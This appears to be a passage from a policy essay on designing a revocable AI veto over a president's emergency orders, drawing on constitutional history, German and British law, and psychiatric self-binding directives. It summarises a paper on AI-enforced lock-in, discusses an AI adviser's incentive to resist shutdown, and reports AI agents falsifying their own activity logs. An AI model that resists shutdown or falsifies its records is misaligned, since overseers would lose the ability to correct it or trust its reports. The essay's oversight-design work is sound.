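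The people who write a permanent rule may be wrong about what deserves permanent protection. In March 1861, the US Congress tried to prevent civil war by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection "express and irrevocable". Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

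A veto over emergency orders is a far better candidate for permanence, but its wording may still become outdated. The president's list covers the use of the army inside the country. If the interior ministry has armed robots in thirty years, and no law classes them as soldiers, the president could send them against protesters without the adviser's signature. If permanence rules out any change to the list, parliament can't close this gap. If it allows additions but not removals, parliament can close the gap but can never narrow the veto again.

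The adviser will change too, since someone will eventually have to replace it. Suppose the replacement misclassifies quarantines as political detention. A country can withdraw a revocable veto while engineers look for the fault, but if the veto is irrevocable, the country has to either wait for the designer to repair the adviser or break its own law.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the veto has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming seriously harmful, meaning that the country would be better off with no veto at all. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance that this has happened after *n* years is

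1 − 0.98ⁿ

or about 18 per cent after 10 years and 64 per cent after 50. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but even a risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to 22 per cent over 50 years.

Reviewing the veto every five years limits how long any harm lasts, though it doesn't make the veto less likely to go wrong. The table shows the average number of years, out of 50, that a country would spend with a sound veto, a harmful one or none. The last two rows include the main danger of reviews, that an abusive president might use one to remove the veto permanently.

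| Arrangement | Sound veto | Harmful veto | No veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | 31 years | 19 years | 0 |
| Reviews correct every fault | 47 years | 3 years | 0 |
| Each review has a 50% chance of correcting a fault | 44 years | 6 years | 0 |
| Reviews correct every fault, but each carries a 5% risk of capture | 38 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| Reviews correct every fault, but each carries a 10% risk of capture | 31 years | 2 years | 17 years |

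On these figures, permanence gives the country more years with a sound veto only if the risk of capture at each review is above about 10 per cent. Even then, permanence also leaves the country with a harmful veto for far longer. But the table counts all years equally, which favours reviews. An abusive president would remove the veto just when the country most needed it, so the years without it could be unusually dangerous.

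The result also depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that the veto is completely safe or that it has a 4 per cent risk each year. The average risk in the first year is still 2 per cent, but the chance of serious harm is about 17 per cent after 10 years and 44 per cent after 50, because half of such vetoes never fail. Ten years without serious harm would then be some evidence that the country's veto is safe. If the risk instead rises as the country changes and the statute doesn't, that record would be much less reassuring.

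Reviews may not be independent either. The third row assumes that each review has a fresh chance of finding a fault that earlier ones missed. If the reviewers rely on the adviser's own account of its record, they may all miss the same fault.

### Why an AI veto might not fade

Human rules meant to be permanent tend to weaken with time, because officials retire, new judges read old words differently, and people stop enforcing rules they no longer believe in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could prevent this decay by letting people build institutions that would pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

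Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Computers can store many copies of them in different places and use error correction to repair damaged ones. They could also store an AI that understands the goals and can apply them to new cases. A future official could start up the original AI and ask it about a new technology, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a modern one.

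The institution would then have to stop its AI systems from changing their goals as they learned. It could regularly reset them to an earlier version, have several copies judge each hard case, and use less experienced copies to supervise the others. It could even keep its systems away from arguments that might change their values.

Finally, it would have to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume here that it already has uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AI systems could do all its essential work and watch everyone else, so it would not depend on soldiers or officials who might rebel. According to the paper, computing power probably comparable to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour in 2022.

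Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are less sure about keeping the goals stable than about storing them or defending the institution, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI the intended goals.

The president's adviser would have very little of this power. It signs documents and relies on people to respect its signature, so its veto could still lose its force if the police and courts stopped respecting it. But according to the paper, an institution can become more stable gradually. If a parliament made the veto slightly harder to remove every ten years while AI took over more police work, the veto could become permanent without parliament ever having voted to make it so.

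The paper also gives reasons to want stability, such as preserving basic human rights. It suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A veto that only parliament can revoke fits that description better than an irrevocable one.

### Binding successors and citizens

Someone who gives an AI a permanent veto over their own gambling mainly binds themselves. They may regret it, as Parfit's nobleman regretted signing away his land, but they chose the limit and bear most of the harm. A president who grants an AI a veto also binds other people. Even if the veto ended with the president's term, citizens would suffer if it blocked a quarantine. An irrevocable veto would also bind later presidents and voters not yet born.

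*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789) considers whether one generation may bind the next. Jefferson thought the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden those who come after them. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. The people who had agreed to a law would then no longer be a majority, so he concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

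People live longer today, so the term would now be longer. Even within Jefferson's 19 years, a veto with a 2 per cent annual risk of becoming seriously harmful would have about a 32 per cent chance of doing so.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that a new generation can repeal laws it dislikes. He answered that repeal is harder than it looks, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them. A revocable veto has the same problem, since most citizens might want to end it and still be unable to get parliament to vote on it.

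In his reply of February 1790, in *The Madison-Jefferson Exchange on the Ratification and the Bill of Rights*, James Madison raised practical objections. A constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age and might encourage new factions. If people failed to renew the laws in time, most property rights would lapse, and violent struggles might follow. Madison also thought that a generation could fairly leave some debts to its successors, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion, because later generations would benefit too.

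A veto that prevented a dictatorship might benefit later generations, as some debts do. But a debt ends once it is paid, while an irrevocable veto continues however much good or harm it has done. Madison wanted the burdens one generation leaves to be no greater than the benefits, and nobody can ensure this if the veto is permanent.

Madison's main answer was tacit assent. He thought that if people live under a law without objecting, one may infer that they accept it. This inference works reasonably well for a law they can repeal, but if they can't repeal it, they may be silent only because they see no point in objecting. So his argument supports letting a veto continue until someone revokes it, but gives little support to making it irrevocable.

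### Holmes and Waldron on constitutional limits

The broader dispute is whether a democracy can limit its own future choices and still govern itself. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution made two centuries ago can have so much power over people today. His answer, as Kis (2009) explains it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people can't act together until they have settled how to make decisions. If they could easily reopen that question, they would never get to anything else. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, quotes Holmes's comparison of constitutions to "the rules of grammar", which let people take part.

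This is a good reason to protect elections and the legislature, because later majorities need both in order to decide anything. It is a weaker reason for a veto over detention or the use of the army, although a government can use either to prevent a fair election. It also doesn't require permanence, because Holmes argues only that the procedure should be hard for later generations to revise.

Jeremy Waldron's *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) is on the other side of this debate. Kis describes three of Waldron's objections to comparing a constitution with Ulysses' ropes. First, outbreaks of public panic are brief, so a delay would deal with them. Second, Ulysses has lost his reason under the Sirens' spell, whereas a later majority may simply disagree with an earlier one. Third, Ulysses' crew follow exact instructions, whereas judges must decide for themselves what abstract principles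 mean.

The option of a delay considerably weakens the case for permanence. If a bombing makes parliament want to abolish the veto, a six-month wait before repeal will usually let the panic pass. Permanence adds protection only against people who still want to end the veto after six months. Some of them may be planning to persecute a minority, but others may have good evidence that the adviser is failing.

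A narrow statute partly answers the objection about interpretation. An adviser that checks whether a detention order names each detainee is following a fixed instruction, much as Ulysses' crew did, while one that has to decide whether an act was "violent" is acting more like a judge.

Kis thinks Waldron's objections go too far, because they would also rule out elected parliaments, whose members are a small minority of citizens and use their own judgement rather than following exact instructions. Kis argues that people can reasonably commit themselves to the procedure most likely to reach good decisions, even when nobody is panicking. An AI veto might qualify if it had a good record. But Kis also says a community governs itself only if citizens ultimately rule their officials, which is hard to reconcile with an official they can never remove.

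Rothwell thinks both sides wrongly assume that only commitments people choose for themselves can bind them. If she is right, citizens might have to respect a veto they never voted for, but it doesn't follow that they may never end it.

### Germany's unamendable rule

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains a rule that no parliamentary majority can change. Two thirds of each legislative chamber can amend most of the constitution, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

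Judges have left room for change within this rule. In 1998 parliament amended the Basic Law to let investigators listen in on private homes. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the Federal Constitutional Court found the amendment compatible with Article 79(3). But it held that human dignity gives a core of private life absolute protection, so surveillance must never intrude on it, however useful to the police. According to *The Decision of the Bundesverfassungsgericht of March 3, 2004* (2019), the court found the ordinary law on such surveillance partly unconstitutional.

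Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for up to twelve years and can't seek a second term, so new judges regularly take over deciding what "human dignity" requires. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law makes some principles permanent but not the people who interpret them. An irrevocable AI veto would make the interpreter permanent too, unless the law let people replace the AI while keeping the veto.

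*Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the press release on the court's ruling about the treaty that reformed the European Union, explains that the German people have given their representatives no mandate to change the protected principles. The people still hold the power to make a new constitution, which Germany would need, for instance, to join a European federal state. The court left open whether the principles would bind the people even then. Parliament therefore could not remove a veto protected by a rule like Article 79(3), but the veto would not be fully irrevocable if the people could end it by adopting a new constitution.

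### Can a parliament give up a power for ever?

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined the related puzzle of whether a parliament that can make any law can make one that its successors can't repeal. He distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. With *continuing* power, every parliament can do anything except bind later parliaments. With *self-embracing* power, a parliament can also limit its successors, and so permanently give up part of its own power. Hart compared the puzzle to asking whether an all-powerful God could choose to stop being all-powerful.

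Hart thought logic allows either kind. Which one a country has depends on the rule its courts and officials accept, and in Britain they accepted continuing power. In such a country, a statute that calls the veto irrevocable would not make it so, because the next parliament could repeal the statute by an ordinary vote.

Where parliament's power is self-embracing, the wording matters. If the law contains the sentence "Parliament may not repeal the veto," a later parliament might repeal that sentence first and then the veto. To prevent this, the sentence would have to protect itself as well. Article 79(3) doesn't explicitly protect itself, although German lawyers generally read it as if it did.

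Even a carefully worded rule depends on officials continuing to accept it. If courts and police came to believe that the adviser was causing great harm, they might recognise a repeal that the text forbids. This would be a dangerous way to correct a mistake, because an abusive president could ask them to recognise the repeal of a sound veto. But it means that human officials can still change a rule written to be permanent. If AI systems did the work of the courts and police, and their designer had trained them never to recognise a repeal, the country would lose that last resort, and the designer would have settled Hart's question for it.

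## Choosing who can revoke the veto and how

A veto may not constrain a president who can lift it at will, but if nobody can lift it, there is no lawful remedy for a faulty adviser. A drafter therefore needs a revocation procedure that a president can't complete in the middle of an abuse, but that other people can complete when the adviser fails.

People may want to issue a single order that the adviser wrongly blocked, remove a faulty adviser, or end the requirement for the president to get consent. The first two may be urgent. Ending the requirement hardly ever is, so that procedure can be slow.

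### Five options between "at will" and "never"

Three situations are a useful test of any procedure for revoking the veto. In the first, the president wants to jail opposition candidates before an election ten days away. In the second, the adviser wrongly blocks a quarantine that must start within two days. In the third, an update has made the adviser sign everything the president sends it.

| Procedure | Jailing candidates | Blocked quarantine | Adviser that signs everything |
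|---|---|---|---|
| President revokes after 30 days' notice | Prevented, unless the president gave notice earlier | Too slow | President has no reason to revoke |
| Parliament revokes | Prevented, unless the president controls parliament | Works only if parliament meets in time | Works if parliament finds out and is independent |
| President and parliament revoke together | Prevented, unless both agree to revoke | Too slow if either hesitates | President can refuse |
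| Veto expires unless parliament renews it | Prevented until the expiry date | Too slow | Continues until the expiry date |
| Human panel overrides one block | Prevented, unless the panel approves the order | Works if the panel is quick | No effect, because there is no block to override |

Requiring both the president and parliament to agree protects a bad adviser as well as a good one, although this arrangement, which Parfit's nobleman made with his wife, looks safest. A president who has gained control of the adviser through its designer would withhold consent to its removal.

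Expiry has a different weakness, because it lets a president end the veto without a vote. If the president's party sets parliament's timetable, it can keep the renewal off the agenda until the veto expires. An override has the advantage of leaving the veto in place for the next order, but a panel that approves every override request has in effect abolished the veto.

No single procedure works in all three situations, so a drafter will have to combine several. Older institutions have tried most of them.

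### The House of Lords

The British parliament replaced the House of Lords' veto with a power to delay. The Lords, its unelected chamber, could once reject any bill, and in 1909 it blocked the government's budget. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* explains that an Act of 1911 left the Lords only the power to delay most bills for up to two parliamentary sessions, and an Act of 1949 shortened the delay to one year. In practice, a government must wait at least 13 months to overrule the Lords, or one month for a bill on tax or spending.

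Apart from tax and spending bills, the elected House of Commons has overruled the Lords this way only seven times, most recently to pass the Hunting Act 2004. The possibility of being overruled also influences the Lords, who on three other occasions accepted a bill after it came back for a second session.

*The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) describes the conditions. The Lords count as having rejected a bill if they haven't finished with it when the session ends, so they can't veto it by doing nothing. The Commons must also pass an identical bill in the second session, with narrow exceptions, so the government can't use the wait to add something new. A law revoking the AI's veto could work similarly, with Parliament passing it once, waiting, and then confirming it in the same words.

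In Britain, the Commons used the 1911 procedure for bypassing the Lords to pass the 1949 Act, which made bypassing them quicker. A parliament loyal to the president could likewise use a fast procedure to shorten the notice period for revocation, so the statute should bar anyone from using its fast procedures to amend it.

Whoever controls the legislative timetable may also be able to block revocation. The bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, which ran out of time in the Lords in 2026, came from an ordinary member of parliament rather than the government. England and Fox point out that such a member can't schedule debates, so an attempt by the Commons to overrule the Lords could fail for lack of time. A president's party could similarly block a motion to remove the adviser by never scheduling a vote on it. Guaranteeing a vote whenever a quarter of the members request one would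 prevent this.

The Acts exclude any bill that would extend a parliament beyond its five-year limit, so a Commons majority can't use them to keep itself in office. This exclusion is worth copying for orders that postpone an election.

### Two thirds of Congress

The American constitution lets Congress override the president's veto, but only by a two-thirds vote in each house. Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*, a list of the bills he has vetoed, reproduces the clause. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to return a bill with objections, or it becomes law without a signature. When the houses vote on a returned bill, each records how every member voted.

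An AI veto needs a deadline for the same reason, since a crashed adviser shouldn't be able to block an order by failing to respond. The statute could send an order to a human panel if the adviser hasn't answered within six hours. The American clause also shows what happens if nobody is available to receive an objection. If Congress's adjournment prevents the president from returning a bill, the bill fails unless the president signs it, and Congress can't override this "pocket veto". Similarly, if the human panel didn't sit in August, nobody could overturn the adviser's blocks until September.

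Two thirds is a demanding threshold, and Congress has overridden only about 4 per cent of presidential vetoes. A country can also end up with this threshold by accident. The *Fact Sheet* from POGO, an American watchdog group, describes the safeguards in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A state of emergency would end after a year unless renewed, and Congress could end one at any time by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature.

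In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress couldn't use resolutions of that kind, so Congress amended the Act to require a resolution the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes used to take a simple majority and now takes two thirds of each house, according to the Niskanen Center's *Testimony*.

President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in February 2019. Manne and Weinberger report in *Trust the Process* that the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. Neither house had the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto, and the emergency was still in force more than a year later.

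The Act's other safeguards are weak because they depend on the president's restraint or Congress's diligence. Presidents can renew emergencies themselves, so the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency (U.S. House of Representatives, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*), but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them.

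A motion to remove the AI adviser should not need the president's signature. If it did, and the country copied the American rule for overriding vetoes, a president with the support of just over a third of one house could keep an adviser that signed everything. The drafter should also write the removal procedure into the constitution, since a court could strike it out of an ordinary law, as happened to Congress.

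### Patients who bind themselves

Mental health law has the closest modern equivalent to Ulysses' ropes. In a *self-binding directive*, a patient who is well asks doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

A patient in a crisis may insist that they are well and want to cancel their directive, so somebody has to judge whether they are fit to decide. The Dutch text published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, requires an independent doctor or another designated expert to certify, when the patient writes the directive, that the patient can reasonably assess their own interests. The directive must state what triggers treatment, how long treatment may last, when it ends and how long the directive is valid. The patient can withdraw it early, but only through the same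 procedure, including a new certificate. A patient who has lost the capacity to assess their interests therefore can't cancel the directive until they recover it.

Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that before anyone acts on the directive, another independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment.

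Germany has no formal requirements for withdrawing a directive. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because German patients can use directives to refuse treatment, even when refusing is dangerous. Someone who cancels a refusal is accepting care, which carries relatively little risk. A drafter could likewise make an item on the president's list harder to remove if removing it wrongly would do more damage. Parliament might need only a simple majority to exempt a new kind of disaster relief, but two thirds to let the president postpone elections.

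In a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). The researchers analysed written reasons from 565 of them. Of this group, 82 per cent were in favour, and about nine in ten of those in favour said that illness distorted their thinking.

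Another 12 per cent of the 565 were against. Two fifths of them objected that a person's thinking can still be valid when they are unwell. One described their manic periods as happy and productive, and doubted that a psychiatrist would ever agree. Others worried that a directive would go out of date, and one found it daunting to be "committed to it forever". Only 5.6 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey, so its results may not represent people with bipolar disorder in general.

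These patients knew from earlier episodes how illness changes their judgement. A president rarely has such experience, and no medical test can detect a wish to jail the opposition. Doctors who certified whether a president was fit to revoke the veto would also gain great political power. It would be safer for a human institution to judge the order itself, by checking whether there is an epidemic and whether the people the order targets have been exposed.

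The Dutch procedure is also too slow. Authorising treatment can take more than four weeks, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries. For a Dutch study with the same main title, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 patients, professionals and policy specialists, who reported that a crisis can develop within days. In one case, a patient had asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward learned of her directive only a week later.

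van Melle and colleagues support a faster procedure, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply jointly, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. Dutch law already has two speeds for compulsory care in general. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that a mayor can authorise temporary care in an urgent case, while a judge decides on the regular kind. An AI veto could use two speeds as well, with a panel that quickly allows a single order for a short time and a parliament that takes longer over anything permanent.

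### What happens when the adviser is off

The rule for when the veto lapses matters as much as the procedure for revoking it, because a president who can't revoke the veto may be able to have the adviser switched off.

Suppose the adviser signs 20 per cent of abusive orders and 97 per cent of legitimate ones, as in the earlier examples. The table compares this with what would happen after a shutdown under different lapse rules. The panels' figures are invented for illustration.

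| Situation | Abusive orders that take effect | Legitimate orders that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser running | 20% | 97% |
| Off, and orders become permitted | 100% | 100% |
| Off, and orders stay blocked | 0% | 0% |
| Off, and orders pass to a strict panel | 10% | 95% |
| Off, and orders pass to a lenient panel | 60% | 99% |

If orders become permitted when the adviser is off, a president can raise an abusive order's chance of taking effect from 20 to 100 per cent by switching the adviser off. The president could claim the shutdown was for maintenance, have the police detain the opposition, and restart the adviser within hours. The country would then have to guard the off switch against its own government, which would also make honest shutdowns harder.

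If orders stay blocked while the adviser is off, the president gains nothing by shutting it down, but a shutdown becomes very damaging. Officials would keep running an adviser that wrongly blocked half of all quarantines, because turning it off would block them all. The designer could also demand almost any price for its next contract, because withdrawing the service would take away the government's emergency powers. A foreign hacker could take away the same powers by knocking the adviser offline.

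If orders pass to a strict panel once the adviser is shut down, the shutdown has little effect on which orders get through. The president can switch off a faulty adviser at any time but then needs the panel's consent. An adviser whose goal is to prevent abuses also has much less incentive to resist shutdown than if shutdown lifted its blocks. This helps meet Carey and Everitt's condition that shutting an AI down should do no harm on average.

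A lenient panel would let the president get around the veto. If it approves 60 per cent of abusive orders, the president can triple such an order's chance of success by switching the adviser off and sending the order to the panel. The panel therefore has to be at least as strict as the adviser about abuses, and nearly as good at recognising real emergencies.

This rule also answers an objection to delaying revocation, which rests on a principle in GARP's essay that a human authority must be able to revoke an AI's mandate immediately. With a panel ready to take over, people can end the AI's power within minutes while the president still needs somebody's consent. A simple majority in parliament could then have the adviser switched off or replaced immediately, while freeing the president from needing consent would take a two-thirds majority and a 30-day wait.

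The statute should treat the adviser as off if it hasn't answered within six hours, whether the cause is a vote, a power cut or a decision by the designer. Orders the adviser has already blocked should stay blocked until the panel decides, and the panel should see the adviser's reasons. Orders the adviser has already signed should run until their normal expiry date.

### What the panel needs

A panel that takes over from the adviser must always be available, so it needs substitutes and a duty rota. Like the adviser, it needs information that doesn't come from the president. Its members need practice, which they can get by reviewing a sample of the orders the adviser signs. The police must know that the panel's refusal has the same force as the adviser's.

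Panel members also need protection from the president. No detention order should ever apply to them, and the president shouldn't control their jobs or salaries. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing any supervisor by asking who can dismiss them and who pays their pension. They recommend that the AI companies under supervision pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own supervisors. In the president's country, a budget that parliament fixes years in advance would protect the panel in much the same way.

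The panel may still miss its deadline, and the best default depends on the order. An order to send soldiers to a flood could then take effect for three days, but an order to suspend the legislature should stay blocked, because the president could otherwise force it through by keeping the panel from meeting.

### Would the panel make the adviser unnecessary?

If a panel of people can judge emergency orders well enough to replace the adviser, the country might not need the adviser. People could hold the veto directly, as courts and ministers have for centuries, and nobody would have to worry about a designer's updates.

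The reply is that an adviser is faster and can cover more orders. It can read and sign an order within minutes at any hour, while a panel might need a day. In a long emergency, there may also be too many orders for a panel to read. If the police request 2,000 detention orders a month and each of three panel members has to spend two hours on every order, the reviews would take 12,000 hours a month, or about 75 people working full time. If 1 per cent of the orders are abusive and the adviser makes errors at the usual rates, it blocks about 75 of the 2,000. The panel can review those in about 450 hours, the work of three people.

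This reply works well for detention orders but poorly for the rest of the list. Orders to suspend the legislature or postpone an election are so rare that a panel could read every one, and they rarely need an answer within minutes. A drafter should consider leaving the review of these orders to people alone and giving the AI a veto only over orders too numerous for people to check.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the lapse rule. When the adviser is off, all 2,000 orders go to the panel, which can't read that many. The country could keep a reserve of retired judges, or let the police hold people for two days on their own authority while the reserve catches up. If it does neither, switching off the adviser will be too disruptive in practice, even if the statute allows it.

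### A 30-day delay

Suppose the law lets the president revoke the veto alone, but only after 30 days' public notice. Ten days before an election, the president orders the detention of the leading opposition candidates, and the adviser blocks the order. The president gives notice that afternoon, but the veto stays in force until 20 days after the vote, so the delay prevents the abuse.

Suppose the adviser blocks the quarantine in the earlier example, where 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. If the quarantine starts within two days, about 1,600 people will have caught the infection. If the president has to wait for the veto to end, the number infected will have doubled ten times, to more than a million, though it could be lower if many of those exposed are immune or in hiding by then. A shorter delay doesn't solve the problem, because any wait short enough for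 the quarantine is also short enough for the president to detain the candidates before the election.

The delay also does little against a president who plans ahead. A president who gives notice on their first day in office is free of the veto a month later and can detain whoever they like for the rest of the term. The notice warns the public, but the president can describe it as a routine reform. Revocation should therefore require two votes in parliament, with the 30-day delay between them.

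Real emergencies require a fast way to override the AI's block on a single order while leaving the veto itself intact. Suppose a panel of nine can approve a blocked order within 24 hours. A president will try to gain control of this panel, so a drafter should test how it performs when some of its members are the president's allies.

The table shows the chance that the panel approves an order, assuming that allies approve everything, that independent members approve 10 per cent of abusive orders by mistake and 90 per cent of genuine ones, and that each member's vote is independent of the others'.

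| Votes needed out of nine | Abusive order, no allies | Abusive order, two allies | Abusive order, four allies | Genuine order, no allies | Genuine order, no allies, three members absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 41% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 6 | Less than 0.1% | 0.3% | 8% | 99% | 53% |
| 7 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% | 0.9% | 95% | 0% |

If revocation takes a bare majority of five votes, a president who has four allies needs only one more vote and gets it about 40 per cent of the time. Requiring six votes reduces the president's chance of success to 8 per cent, but nearly half of all genuine orders would then fail if three members were absent. Substitutes easily solve that problem, so requiring six votes with substitutes is better than requiring five without them.

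Even 8 per cent is too high if the president can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give about a 57 per cent chance of at least one success. Keeping allies off the panel is better. If the president appoints one member a year to a nine-year term, he or she will have appointed a majority after five years in office. The courts, the opposition and the regional governments could each appoint three members instead, so that none of them could supply six votes alone.

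Assuming that members vote independently is also optimistic, because a bombing would frighten all of them at once. If fear raised each member's chance of approving an abusive order to 50 per cent, a panel with no allies and a six-vote rule would approve it about a quarter of the time.

The statute can limit the damage from a frightened or captured panel. An approval could expire after seven days unless parliament extends it. But a candidate jailed for seven days could still miss the final week of campaigning. So the fast route should not be available for detaining candidates or members of parliament, suspending the legislature or postponing an election, just as the Parliament Acts exclude bills to extend a parliament's term. If an earthquake makes an election impossible, parliament itself can meet and change the date.

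With these limits, the president can get a quarantine approved within a day but can't use the fast route to jail rival candidates. The limits would also block a rare order that the panel should be able to approve, such as quarantining an infected candidate. That order would have to wait for parliament or rely on the candidate's cooperation.

### A checklist for drafters

A proposal for an AI veto should satisfy seven conditions.

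1. **Its scope is narrow.** The statute lists the kinds of order that need consent and the exclusions, such as quarantine and disaster relief. A court decides whether an unusual order is on the list, so that the adviser can't widen its own power.

2. **It doesn't protect itself.** Nobody needs the adviser's consent to change it, replace it, switch it off or stop paying for it, even through an order that would otherwise be on the list.

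3. **A named person carries out the revocation.** Parliament votes, but one official, with a named deputy, certifies the result and tells the police and courts that the veto has ended. In Britain, the Speaker of the Commons similarly certifies that a bill meets the conditions of the Parliament Acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person's name because people can later ask that person to explain the decision.

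4. **It has a lapse rule.** When the adviser is off, orders go to a panel that is at least as strict about abuses and can handle the number of orders the country issues.

5. **It expires.** Parliament must renew the adviser's role every few years, after hearing from people who don't work for the designer or the president. If it fails to renew it in time, the panel takes over, so the president gains nothing by delaying the vote.

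6. **It has a public log.** The log records every block, override and shutdown, and who voted for each override. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let secrecy cover the content of a record but never its existence. Somebody other than the adviser should keep the log, since they report that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs in 2026.

7. **Officials rehearse the revocation.** Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop a system that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Once a year, on a date the panel doesn't know in advance, officials could switch the adviser off for two days and send the panel a mixture of real and invented orders. They should time the panel's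 answers and ask police officers whose consent an order now needs. A local commander who is still waiting for the adviser's signature on the second day has found a fault that the country needs to fix before an emergency.
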